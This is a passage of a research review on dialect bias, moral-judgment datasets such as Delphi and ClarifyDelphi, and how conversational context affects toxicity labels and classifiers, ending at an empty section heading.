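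Topic could explain part of the disparity. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) found that certain topics in the Founta collection were disproportionately both linked to AAE and labeled abusive. Annotators might then be reacting to what people were discussing, regardless of dialect.

Harris and colleagues tested the effect of swearing by having software replace the swear words and slurs in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning. A classifier trained on the Davidson collection labeled 96 percent of the originals offensive and 64 percent of the edited versions. A classifier trained on the Founta collection labeled 28 percent of the originals "hate" and about 5 percent of the edited versions. Grammar made little difference, since tweets with constructions such as habitual "be" got about the same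 labels as AAE tweets in general.

So profanity matters a great deal, but calling it a confound is debatable, because a confound is something other than dialect that happens to accompany it. "His ass" belongs to the dialect, where it commonly adds emphasis, and a white annotator's sense of how rude it is comes from a different variety of English. Removing such words from the comparison therefore removes part of the dialect being compared. Replacing them also left 64 percent of the tweets flagged, though the replacement was imperfect. In a check of 50 edited tweets, it had removed every swear word and kept the meaning in 78 percent.

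*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) tested six scoring tools on four datasets, two of them transcribed interviews. Most of the tools showed bias against African American English expressions, even after the study controlled statistically for grammar, word categories and meaning together.

The most direct way to hold the topic constant is to write the same message in two dialects and compare the scores. The result depends on how accurate the translations are.

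### Reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during its training. They used paired texts in what they call White Mainstream English and African American Language. They took 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, from a standard test of reward models, and used software to rewrite the questions and both answers in African American Language. Speakers of the dialect had checked the software's grammar and pronunciation rules.

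A reward model is correct when it scores the better answer higher. The models were correct on 70 to 89 percent of the questions in White Mainstream English. Every model did worse on the translated texts, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model rightly preferred a refusal when the original question asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the question was translated as "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model preferred the answer that gave a number.

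The models also gave higher scores to the White Mainstream English version of an answer, whichever dialect the question was in. All 17 did so when the question was in African American Language. A chatbot trained with such a model would learn to steer the conversation toward White Mainstream English.

Two features of the design weaken these findings. The software translated the answers too, so the accuracy test covers the rare case of a chatbot replying in African American Language. The translations can also be awkward. Linguistics students who speak the dialect rated one tool's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but 3.01 for naturalness, and one translated answer misspells "upload" as "uploat". A model may score such answers low because of odd spelling rather than dialect.

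Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents. Only six reward models scored White Mainstream English higher, while nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. The texts came without a prompt, which is unusual input for a reward model, but the result leaves open whether these models score the dialect lower when people write it.

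Speakers also don't necessarily want a chatbot to copy their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Steering toward standard English is therefore weak evidence of harm on its own. The drop in accuracy is more worrying, because it affects which answers the model rewards and not only their style.

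### Filters and chatbots since 2025

Classifiers still show this pattern. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity model, scored AAE text 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. Ghimire adds that, because of this difference, applying the same seemingly neutral threshold to everyone leads to more removals for AAE speakers.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. The study used a language model to translate 4,616 harmful and harmless requests into five varieties of English. Translation into most of the dialects made NSFW-T, an open filter, flag more harmless requests. OpenAI's moderation service instead caught fewer of the harmful ones.

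| Variety of English | Harmless requests flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful requests caught by OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

One of the ordinary, harmless requests described an unmade bed with an open laptop on it, and NSFW-T's score for it rose from 0.07 in standard English to 0.69 in AAE. The effect varied by dialect. Indian English made no difference to this filter, and Jamaican English lowered its false positives. OpenAI's mistake leaves dialect speakers with less protection from harmful content.

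A filter might react badly to any unfamiliar spelling. To check this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard requests until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, according to a measure of textual similarity. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) used a similar control for a different task, in which chatbots associated writers with traits such as "careless" and "rural". On every trait except "friendly", the models were more biased against dialect than against text with added errors.

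Kim and colleagues also retrained a filter of the same type on standard English only. Its rate of wrongly flagging harmless requests differed between the dialects and standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. Each translated request kept the label of its original, so annotators misreading dialect did not cause this gap. It arose because the training data contained no dialect, and it almost vanished once dialect texts made up 1 percent of that data. This is encouraging, but the same language model had written the dialect texts for both training and testing, and real speakers vary far more.

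Filters may also contribute to this shortage. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Nicholas Deas and colleagues showing that quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American Language from the data used to train language models. African American Language makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets.

Haq and Saldías asked two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to respond briefly to 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. They almost never refused requests written in African American English (AAE) or Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English, but their answers to those requests were more negative on sensitive topics.

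In the experiment with annotators, they became more lenient when they learned an author's race, but the chatbots became more cautious when a user stated his race, so the effect of naming a race depends on how the annotator or model has learned to respond to it. Haq and Saldías describe earlier work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which found that chatbots spoke well of African Americans when race was explicit but still judged them negatively when only the dialect suggested it. A test that states the author's race can therefore miss a prejudice against the dialect.

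Real users also get worse answers that a count of refusals would miss. The German broadcaster DW reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested ChatGPT in 2024 with varieties of English from places such as India, Ireland and Nigeria. Its replies to these varieties were 18 percent worse for stereotyping, 25 percent worse for demeaning content and 15 percent worse for condescension than its replies to American or British English.

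The prompts weaken Haq and Saldías's experiment. The AAE version asks the model to "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which is garbled in any dialect, and Haq and Saldías concede that their prompts may not match how people write. *EnDive*, a set of tests in five dialects, shows that better translations are possible. It gave a language model examples verified by native speakers, and human evaluators rated the resulting translations at least 6.02 out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality. Pairs written by speakers themselves, in answer to the same request, would remove the remaining doubt about whether a model is reacting to the dialect or to an imitation of it.

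## Moral verdicts on one-line descriptions

Annotators who label toxicity read what somebody wrote, but many datasets that teach models right from wrong give annotators only a one-line description of an action, such as "breaking a promise to a friend", with the circumstances left out. A researcher can usually find the thread a comment came from, but there are no circumstances to find for the broken promise, because the line doesn't refer to any particular promise or friend. An annotator can only imagine a typical case and judge that. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) note in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that many such lines could be about anybody, as in "stealing money if you are bored".

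### How added facts reverse a verdict

Most people would call breaking a promise to a friend wrong. Each row of this table adds a fact to the rows above it.

| What we know | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| You broke a promise to a friend. | Wrong |
| You had promised to help him move house, but your daughter was rushed to hospital that morning. | Fine |
| You spent six hours in the waiting room playing a game on your phone and never told him. | Inconsiderate |
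| Your brother had already told him, and was carrying boxes in your place. | Fine |

Each earlier verdict was reasonable given what the judge knew at the time. Such judgements are defeasible, meaning that further facts can overturn them. A valid deductive argument, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises are added. Researchers call a fact that supports the first verdict a strengthener and one that undermines it a weakener.

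A label of "wrong" for the first row therefore records a default judgment. If two annotators disagree about that row, their labels don't show whether they have different morals or whether one is picturing the hospital and the other a cancelled lunch.

### What the datasets record

| Dataset | What people judge or write | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Scenarios chosen to be clear-cut | Whether the behaviour is ethical under one of five approaches, such as utilitarianism |
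| Social Chemistry 101 | Snippets of real-life situations | Rules of thumb that join a judgement to an action, such as "It's dangerous to set a fire" |
| Scruples | Anecdotes from real life, and pairs of short action descriptions | A community's verdict on each anecdote, and which action of a pair is less ethical |
| Moral Stories | Writing prompts based on Social Chemistry 101 | Seven-sentence stories with a moral and an immoral action |

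Much of this material comes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers for a verdict. The Scruples anecdotes therefore include some of the circumstances, though only those the narrator chose to tell.

ETHICS avoids the broken-promise problem by choosing cases where added facts would rarely change the verdict. This makes the labels more reliable, but a good score is only weak evidence of how a model handles cases people find hard.

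The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus instead records which moral concerns a tweet expresses. Its categories come from moral foundations theory, which *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) summarises as five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A tweet that calls a protest "a disgrace to the flag" would presumably count as an appeal to loyalty, whatever the annotator thinks of the protest. Annotators can label it without knowing what happened at the protest, though sarcasm could still mislead them.

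### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, where anyone could type in an action and get a verdict such as "It's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* how they trained it on 1.7 million judgements, which they call the Commonsense Norm Bank. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry 101, and the rest from Moral Stories, ETHICS and a collection of social media posts labeled for offensiveness. Many of the 1.7 million repeat another judgement in a different form. For example, they used software to turn "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained the model to disagree with the second statement.

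Some of the training examples did include circumstances. In one, Mike goes to a boxing gym. Another adds that he has failed a big test, and a third adds that he wants to work off his frustration. In a side experiment, a model trained on a mix of bare and detailed descriptions was right 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 87.1 percent for a model trained on about seven times as many examples, all bare. This is fairly direct evidence that circumstances help a model learn moral verdicts.

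Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.8 percent for Delphi and 60.2 percent for GPT-3, a general language model of the time, but the two figures measure different things. Delphi's figure averages two ratings (91.2 and 94.3 percent) in which crowd workers said whether its answers were plausible. GPT-3's figure averages automatic scores. On the plausibility test, GPT-3 reached 82.8 percent after seeing thirty examples. Plausibility is also a lenient standard for one-line descriptions, because a worker can often imagine circumstances that make a verdict reasonable. When Delphi had to choose between good, bad and "up to the individual", it matched the dataset 80.4 percent of the time.

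Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context. Delphi classified 88.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 75.4 percent for the better of two GPT-3 set-ups. Delphi labelled mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as acceptable "if you live in the middle of nowhere".

Other changes of wording that should not have mattered also changed Delphi's verdicts. It approved of practising drums at 12:00 and 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It called torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but said torturing one "if others don't see it" was "okay", as was genocide "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi considered spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay and spending $15 billion wasteful.

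Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi 16 descriptions of people breaking a convention, such as a man who puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. Human respondents had rated such behaviour as barely wrong (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), but Delphi classified 11 of the 16 as wrong. It also disagreed both with the claim that an action can never be wrong if it follows society's traditions and with the claim that such an action may be wrong.

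Thin labels probably contribute to these errors. A person who calls torturing a cat cruel is thinking of the cat's suffering, and so knows that witnesses make no difference. The training data mostly pair an action with a verdict and leave out the reason, so the model can only infer from word patterns which details matter.

### The dispute over averaging

Talat and colleagues published a critique of Delphi a month after its release, objecting that it judges "in a vacuum", with no context beyond the one-line description. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

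Their main objection would apply even if the descriptions were longer. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average guess of an ox's weight at a contest was very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because the average moral opinion, unlike a guess about weight, can't be checked against a measurement. They note that most people in parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma, and a model trained on those people's judgements could learn the prejudice as a moral truth. They add that moral views change through debate, as they did about slavery, and that nobody can debate with a model or hold it responsible. They also argue that an output such as "it's wrong" prescribes how people should behave, even if the system's makers only meant to describe opinion.

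Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions in many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They take no side on whether averaging many judgements brings us closer to moral truth. They also argue that contradictory judgements can be a useful starting point. In the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and judgements about cases until the two fit, and the judgements are expected to conflict at first.

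The reply to the charge of inconsistency is convincing, but the comparison with a survey is weaker. A survey reports how many people hold each view and where they live, whereas Delphi returns one verdict. Jiang and colleagues themselves classify "people think abandoning babies is bad" as description and "abandoning babies is bad" as prescription, and Delphi's answers have the second form. Fraser and colleagues note that an early version answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder" and a later one with "It's acceptable". A 2021 poll, by contrast, reported both the 59 percent of Americans who wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and the 39 percent who wanted it to be illegal.

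The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), presents Delphi more narrowly, as a predictor of US participants' judgements. It states that most of the crowd workers behind the data were educated and white, and that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions.

The journal version describes a hybrid system meant to correct Delphi with explicit rules. The system splits an event into parts, rephrases it and asks Delphi about each piece. It then applies ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and picks the overall verdict with the fewest contradictions. Given "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi approves of the "greater good" part, but the hybrid system still returns a negative verdict. It was 3.7 percent more accurate than Delphi on deliberately tricky questions and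 2 percent less accurate on the Norm Bank. The rules make the verdicts more consistent, but they can't supply facts missing from the description.

### Asking for the missing facts

If you ask someone whether it is wrong to break a promise, they will probably ask "Which promise?" In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to ask such questions. They first showed each of 6,425 one-line situations to five crowd workers, who imagined that a colleague wanted advice and wrote down what they would ask. Two or more workers wrote an identical question in only 10 percent of situations.

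The model then learned by trial and error which questions matter. For each question it tried, a second model made up two answers, one that supported the usual verdict and one that undermined it. Delphi judged the situation once with each answer added, giving probabilities for "bad", "ok" and "good". The model received a larger reward the further apart the two sets of probabilities were, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two.

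Take "offering someone a cup of coffee" and the question "Who did you offer it to?" Suppose Delphi's probabilities for bad, ok and good are (0.9, 0.1, 0) if the answer is "a toddler" and (0, 0.1, 0.9) if it is "a colleague". The average is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45), and the divergence, in bits, is

½ × 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.45) + ½ × 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.45) = 0.9,

out of a maximum of 1. The "ok" terms vanish because that probability never changes. If the question is "When did you offer it?" and Delphi gives the same probabilities for "this morning" and "this afternoon", the divergence is 0 and the question earns nothing.

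Crowd workers then judged the questions on situations the model had not seen. For 44 percent of the questions, they could think of one answer that would support their first verdict and another that would reverse it. They could do so for 37 percent of simple "why" questions. The "why" questions did nearly as well, which suggests that an actor's reasons are often the most important missing fact.

Another version of the system wrote many questions and picked the one whose answers changed Delphi's judgment most. Answers to its questions reversed Delphi's verdict 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for ClarifyDelphi, but people could think of answers that would push the judgment in both directions for only 35 percent of its questions. Delphi's verdicts sometimes change for bad reasons, so a question that changes them may not matter to people. Most of the workers were in the United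 States, and they may not ask what people elsewhere would ask.

Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, directly collected 578,000 circumstances that make 115,000 actions more or less acceptable, with a reason for each. Setting a fire becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "in a field of dry grass". The reason given for the dry grass is that the fire is likely to burn out of control.

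Language models wrote nearly all of the dataset. Rao and colleagues had GPT-3 produce a first batch and used a classifier trained on human quality ratings to remove the bad entries. They trained a smaller model on the rest, had it write a larger batch, and repeated the process. When people checked a sample of 1,000, they accepted 85.9 percent of the circumstances and 98.5 percent of the reasons. If the sample is typical, about 80,000 of the circumstances don't have the effect recorded in the dataset.

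Because the original lines describe no real event, both projects have to invent the missing details. Invented details are good enough for teaching a model which kinds of facts matter. But a moderator or chatbot can learn what actually happened to the person asking only if the system sends the user a question, as ClarifyDelphi can.

### Grading the reasoning

A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so some newer benchmarks also grade the reasoning, but these are still the exception. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' ethical competence and found that the papers focus mainly on whether models match human judgements.

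*MoReBench* (2025) has 1,000 moral scenarios and no answer key of verdicts. Experts wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, about 23 per scenario, and a second expert reviewed each list. Some criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations and its own assumptions, and others whether it explains how the considerations bear on each other. Each criterion is weighted by importance. An answer such as "it depends on what you promised" could earn credit under these criteria, but a yes-or-no label could not record it.

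*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) uses MoReBench to test whether existing evaluations can detect the moral reasoning that models can already do. A model that misses a criterion may have reasoned badly, or the criterion may be a point that one expert cared about and other competent people would skip. The study had models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, write their own criteria for 100 of the scenarios, and checked how many of the experts' points they covered. The concern is reasonable, because five crowd workers rarely asked the same question about one situation, so a list by one expert and a reviewer is unlikely to include everything that matters.

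Two other studies change the scenario and check whether the verdict changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies circumstances that are known to reverse people's verdicts. Earlier work that it reviews found that models agree with people in clear cases but become uncertain, or exaggerate human biases, in complicated ones. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) puts irrelevant text in front of a dilemma, which should not change the verdict. A model needs to pass both kinds of test, because one that never changes its verdict would do perfectly on the second, and one that changes it at random would sometimes look sensitive on the first. Delphi's verdicts on the lawn and the drums pass one kind of test and fail the other.

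### Would judges agree if they knew more?

One view is that much moral disagreement in these datasets comes from missing facts. If one annotator imagines a cancelled lunch and another a betrayed secret, telling both what the promise was should make them disagree less. Some evidence supports this. Workers in the ClarifyDelphi study often wanted to know the same thing, though they rarely used the same words. When told that a man ignores a comment and laughs about it with his boss, four of the five asked what the comment was. People also accepted that most of the circumstances in Rao and colleagues' study made an action better or worse. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues report that adding context to their 259 situations always moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's. They also cite research in law and anthropology on moral similarities between cultures.

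But most of this is agreement about direction, and people can agree on direction while disagreeing about the verdict. Suppose Ann and Ben rate how acceptable it is to break a promise to a friend, from 0 to 10, and call anything from 5 upwards acceptable. Ann says 1 and Ben says 3, so both call it wrong. Then they learn that the friend had broken the same promise twice before. Ann moves to 3 and Ben to 6. They agree that the new fact makes breaking the promise more acceptable, but they now disagree about whether it was wrong. Rao and colleagues' data can't show how often this happens, because their labels record only whether a circumstance makes an action more or less acceptable. When they tested the classifier that filtered their data, they also kept only the items on which all three annotators agreed.

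The opposing view is that some disagreements remain even when everyone has the facts, because people weigh the facts differently. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues tested this in 1993 with stories in which nobody gets hurt. In one, which Fraser and colleagues retell, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it because they have heard that dog meat is delicious. People in the United States and Brazil whose morality centred on harm and personal freedom were unlikely to call this wrong, while those who cared more about community or purity were more likely to. More facts would have done little to settle the disagreement, since the stories were written to rule out the most obvious reason to object, that somebody suffered.

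Delphi labelled all five of Haidt's stories wrong. Fraser and colleagues had expected the opposite, because Delphi's answers to moral questionnaires resembled those of young, liberal, educated Americans, and the available information suggested that its annotators were a similar group. Delphi's verdicts on these stories therefore don't reliably represent even the people whose judgements it was trained on.

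Some benchmarks now include disagreement in their design. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) groups its dilemmas by how much people agreed about them. *CLASH* (2025) gives the model a description of a person and asks what that person would decide, with "ambiguous" as a permitted answer. It then asks whether someone who approves of an action would still feel uncomfortable doing it. A yes-or-no label can't record that discomfort, which many people who have broken a promise for a good reason would recognise.

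The two views are compatible, since a dataset can contain both kinds of disagreement. How much there is of each is still unknown, and neither the ClarifyDelphi project nor Rao and colleagues measured it. They would have needed to ask the same people to judge each line before and after adding the facts, and compare the agreement scores. Agreement would probably rise for broken promises, where people mostly want to know the reason, and much less for assisted suicide, where two people can know everything about the patient and still disagree.

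## Whether added context improves labels and safety classifiers

Several teams have asked annotators to judge the same online comments with and without the surrounding conversation, a comparison the moral datasets lack. Some have also tested whether classifiers do better when given that conversation. Context may change many labels without making a classifier more accurate, or it may help a classifier greatly on a few comments without changing its overall score.

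### The same comments with and without the thread

For *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the preceding comment and the discussion title. The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments, or 5.2 percent. Nine of these were labeled toxic only with context, and four only without it. In one of the four, a user asks "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" The writer of the preceding comment had worried that people might misread a flame on top of the gay pride emblem, and the user was asking how they might misread it.

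The five percent figure is low because most Wikipedia comments are harmless with or without context. Only 20 of the 250 were toxic according to at least one group, and 13 of those 20 changed label.

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, ran a larger test on 8,018 tweets from the Founta collection. The same pool of crowd workers judged the tweets twice, about three months apart, once with the earlier tweets in the conversation and once without. Workers called 18 percent of the tweets abusive without context and 10 percent with it. For example, "I'm fucking hanging up now" is a playful reply to someone's joke about how she plans to open her next phone call, but it looks angry on its own. The correlation between swear words and the label "abusive" fell from 0.77 to 0.39 when workers could read the conversation, so they had relied heavily on swearing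 when they couldn't.

In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) used 10,000 news comments that Jigsaw had already collected labels for. Five new annotators labelled each comment after also seeing the one it replied to. In one comment, a person asks another whether he is "just revealing your innate bigotry and racism". Seven in ten annotators who saw this comment alone called it toxic. None of the new annotators did after also seeing the comment it answered, which said that a group of newcomers had ruined the environment in their own country and were coming to do the same again.

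| Study | Texts | Context shown to annotators | Labels that changed | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | Preceding comment and title | 5.2% | More toxic |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | Earlier tweets in the conversation | 13.3% | Less abusive |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | Preceding comment | 5.3% | Less toxic |

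Context can change a label without improving it. For *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia re-examined the 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed in Menini's data, and one of the three sorted them by cause. In 55 percent of cases, the conversation was needed to judge the tweet. In 21 percent, workers who saw only the tweet had made a mistake they could have avoided without context. In 10 percent, workers who saw the conversation had made the mistake, perhaps because its tone misled them. The remaining 14 percent were unclear either way.

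This was one person's reading, but it suggests that context mattered for about 590 tweets, or 7 percent of the collection, rather than all 13 percent whose labels changed. Some labels would change even if the context stayed the same, because three workers voting on a borderline comment will not always produce the same majority. None of the three studies measured this by having two groups label the same comments without context.

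### Why the rates differ

The kinds of text account for some of the difference. Friends on Twitter often swear at each other in fun, so reading the conversation tends to show that they mean no harm. Strangers arguing over a Wikipedia article probably do this less, and reading their conversation more often shows that a polite sentence is sarcastic.

Researchers can also raise the share of comments that context affects by choosing which comments to test. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict how much context would change the judgment of a comment, then used it to pick 250 comments from a collection of about two million. They drew another 250 at random. Context affected 39.6 percent of the picked comments and 17.2 percent of the random ones.

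The 17.2 percent is more than three times the 5.3 percent in the table, although the comments come from the same collection, because the two figures count different kinds of change. The lower figure counts comments whose majority label changed, while the higher one counts comments where the share of annotators who objected moved by more than the two groups' combined standard errors, which estimate how much such shares vary by chance. Counting every change in the share, however small, gives 33.9 percent for the 10,000 comments. That count is too high, because the original labels came from about ten annotators per comment and the new ones from five, and five people can't exactly reproduce a share such as three in ten.

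The wording of the task matters too. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the thread, the workers tended to ignore all of it, so the researchers showed only the preceding comment and asked whether it was less, more or equally toxic. The question made workers read the comment, but it also directed their attention to toxicity in the conversation. This may be one reason context raised perceived toxicity in their study and lowered it in the others, although nobody has tested this. Xenos and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if annotators found it insulting, hateful or profane, among other things. Since a comment's profanity doesn't depend on the thread, such a broad category probably hides some of the effect of context on the other judgments.

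### What 5 percent can do to a score

Pavlopoulos and colleagues also looked for an effect of context on classifiers and found none. Crowd workers labeled another 20,000 Wikipedia comments, half of them with context. The researchers trained classifiers on each half, gave some of them the preceding comment, and tested them against labels from workers who had seen the context. They measured how often a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50 percent. BERT, a widely used language model, reached 75.9 percent without context and 74.5 percent when both the workers and the classifier had the preceding comment. Perspective rose from 79.3 to 81.9 percent when the researchers added the preceding comment before the one to be scored, but chance could explain the rise.

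The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit from added context. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labeled in context were toxic, and each test used a fifth of those, or about 30. The scores had standard errors of roughly 1.5 to 4 points.

A larger test would still face an arithmetical limit. Suppose context matters for a share *p* of comments. If it reduces the error rate on those comments from *e₀* to *e₁* and changes nothing else, overall accuracy rises by

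*p* × (*e₀* − *e₁*).

With *p* at 5 percent, the gain can't exceed five points, and it reaches five only if the classifier was wrong about every context-dependent comment before and right about every one afterwards. A more plausible example, with 10,000 comments, looks like this:

| | Comments | Errors without context | Errors with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context doesn't matter | 9,500 | 450 | 450 |
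| Context matters | 500 | 350 | 50 |
| All comments | 10,000 | 800 (8%) | 500 (5%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 92 to 95 percent, a gain that a noisy test could easily miss. On the 500 comments that depend on context, the error rate falls from 70 to 10 percent. These include rebuttals of racist remarks that look like insults on their own, and overall accuracy is almost no help in predicting how the classifier will treat the people who write them.

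Xenos and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They compared Perspective's scores with the share of annotators who objected to each comment after seeing the context. Adding the preceding comment made no visible difference to Perspective's average error over all 10,000 comments, but it clearly reduced the error on comments where context had changed the share by 0.2 or more. Even there the error stayed high, probably because Perspective was trained on labels from annotators who never saw the thread.

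In Menini and colleagues' study, BERT scored lower with context, but on a harder test. It had a macro F1 of 0.893 when it learned and predicted labels made without context, and 0.766 when it learned and predicted labels made with context and also received the preceding tweet. The first test was easier because its labels followed swear words so closely. From the published counts, I calculate that a classifier that perfectly copied the text-only labels would match the labels made in context on 601 abusive and 6,347 harmless tweets and get the other 1,070 wrong, for a macro F1 of about 0.73. The classifier with context did slightly better than that. Menini and colleagues did not test a text-only classifier on the new labels, so some of the benefit may have come from better training labels rather than from reading the conversation.

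### Language models as readers of threads

Newer language models can follow a conversation much better than these classifiers, but showing them the thread does not always bring their labels closer to people's. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared models with crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12 percent of the harmless comments that did not contain the word "you" and 51 percent of those that contained it four or more times. For a single crowd worker, the figures were 6 and 10 percent. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

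People address each other more often deep in a thread, so this error creates a false trend. In Haiku's labels, the share of toxic comments rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while in the crowd's labels it falls by 0.12. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answers increased the false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level.

People and models also responded to context in opposite ways. Without the preceding comment, human annotators' labels implied that a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely as a harmless one to get a toxic reply. When annotators saw the preceding comment, the figure rose to 3.36. The same context lowered the figure for every language model tested. The people weren't necessarily right, because an annotator who has just read an insult may judge the reply more harshly than it deserves. But a company that replaced its annotators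 with a language model could not assume that it would get the same labels, even if it gave the model the same thread.

Added context may help more in private chats. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) studied harassment in young people's private messages and found the conversation critical for recognising it. Its language model system outperformed classifiers trained mainly on public posts. The systems differed in both model type and context, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from context.

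### MultiPRIDE and the user biographies

For reclaimed slurs, who is speaking matters more, and the preceding comment reveals little about that. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested whether information about the author helps classifiers recognise reclaimed terms. The organisers collected 4,983 social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English containing terms related to LGBTQ+ people. Five native speakers from a pool of 165 judged each post, and the majority vote decided whether the term was reclaimed. Nineteen teams then built classifiers. In one track, the classifiers received only the post. In the other, for Italian and Spanish, they could also use the author's profile biography.

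Twenty-four sets of predictions have a score in both tracks, counting the organisers' own baseline. Fifteen of them were worse with biographies.

| Macro F1 | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Systems scored in both tracks | 15 | 9 |
| Systems that did worse with biographies | 9 | 6 |
| Largest gain | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Largest loss | 0.113 | 0.155 |
| Best score without biographies | 0.898 | 0.778 |
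| Best score with biographies | 0.902 | 0.738 |

The gains are also small in absolute terms. The Italian test had 725 posts, 139 of them reclaimed, and for the better systems a gain of 0.03 amounts to about a dozen more correct answers.

Several teams blamed the biographies. Many contained only generic text such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", and one team that pasted them onto the posts found they diluted the signs of reclamation. In one Spanish post, the author cheerfully reclaims a slur by applying it to themself, but the biography lists only a profession, architect, and a Colombian city. Traina, Santoro and colleagues (2026), whose system gained a little in Italian, suspect in *GRUPPETTOZZO at MultiPRIDE* that a biography helps only when it fits the post's topic.

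Another explanation is that the wording of a post often revealed whether the term was reclaimed. In the Italian test, 451 of the 456 uses of "trans" were not reclaimed, while a spelling of one slur with two letters swapped appeared only in reclaimed posts. A classifier could learn such patterns and do well without knowing anything about the author. The organisers had also searched for posts containing words like "pride" and "rainbow" to find enough reclaimed examples, and they warn that this may have introduced a bias toward such cues. This helps explain why Italian scores were already close to 0.9 without biographies, but not why biographies failed to improve scores in Spanish, where there was much more room for improvement.

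It also matters whether the annotators saw the biographies. Ferrando and colleagues write that biographical information "can support annotators", but in describing the procedure they do not say that the annotation interface displayed it. The question they quote is only about terms "present in the sentence". If the annotators saw only the posts, then only the classifiers had the context, and a classifier that used a biography well would sometimes be marked wrong for it.

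Noisy labels would weaken the test even if the annotators did see the biographies. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for Italian but only 0.30 for Spanish, so even a system that understood every Spanish author would often disagree with the majority label. MultiPRIDE is therefore good evidence that attaching biographies to posts doesn't reliably help present classifiers, but weak evidence about whether knowing the speaker matters.

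### Describing the speaker and the situation

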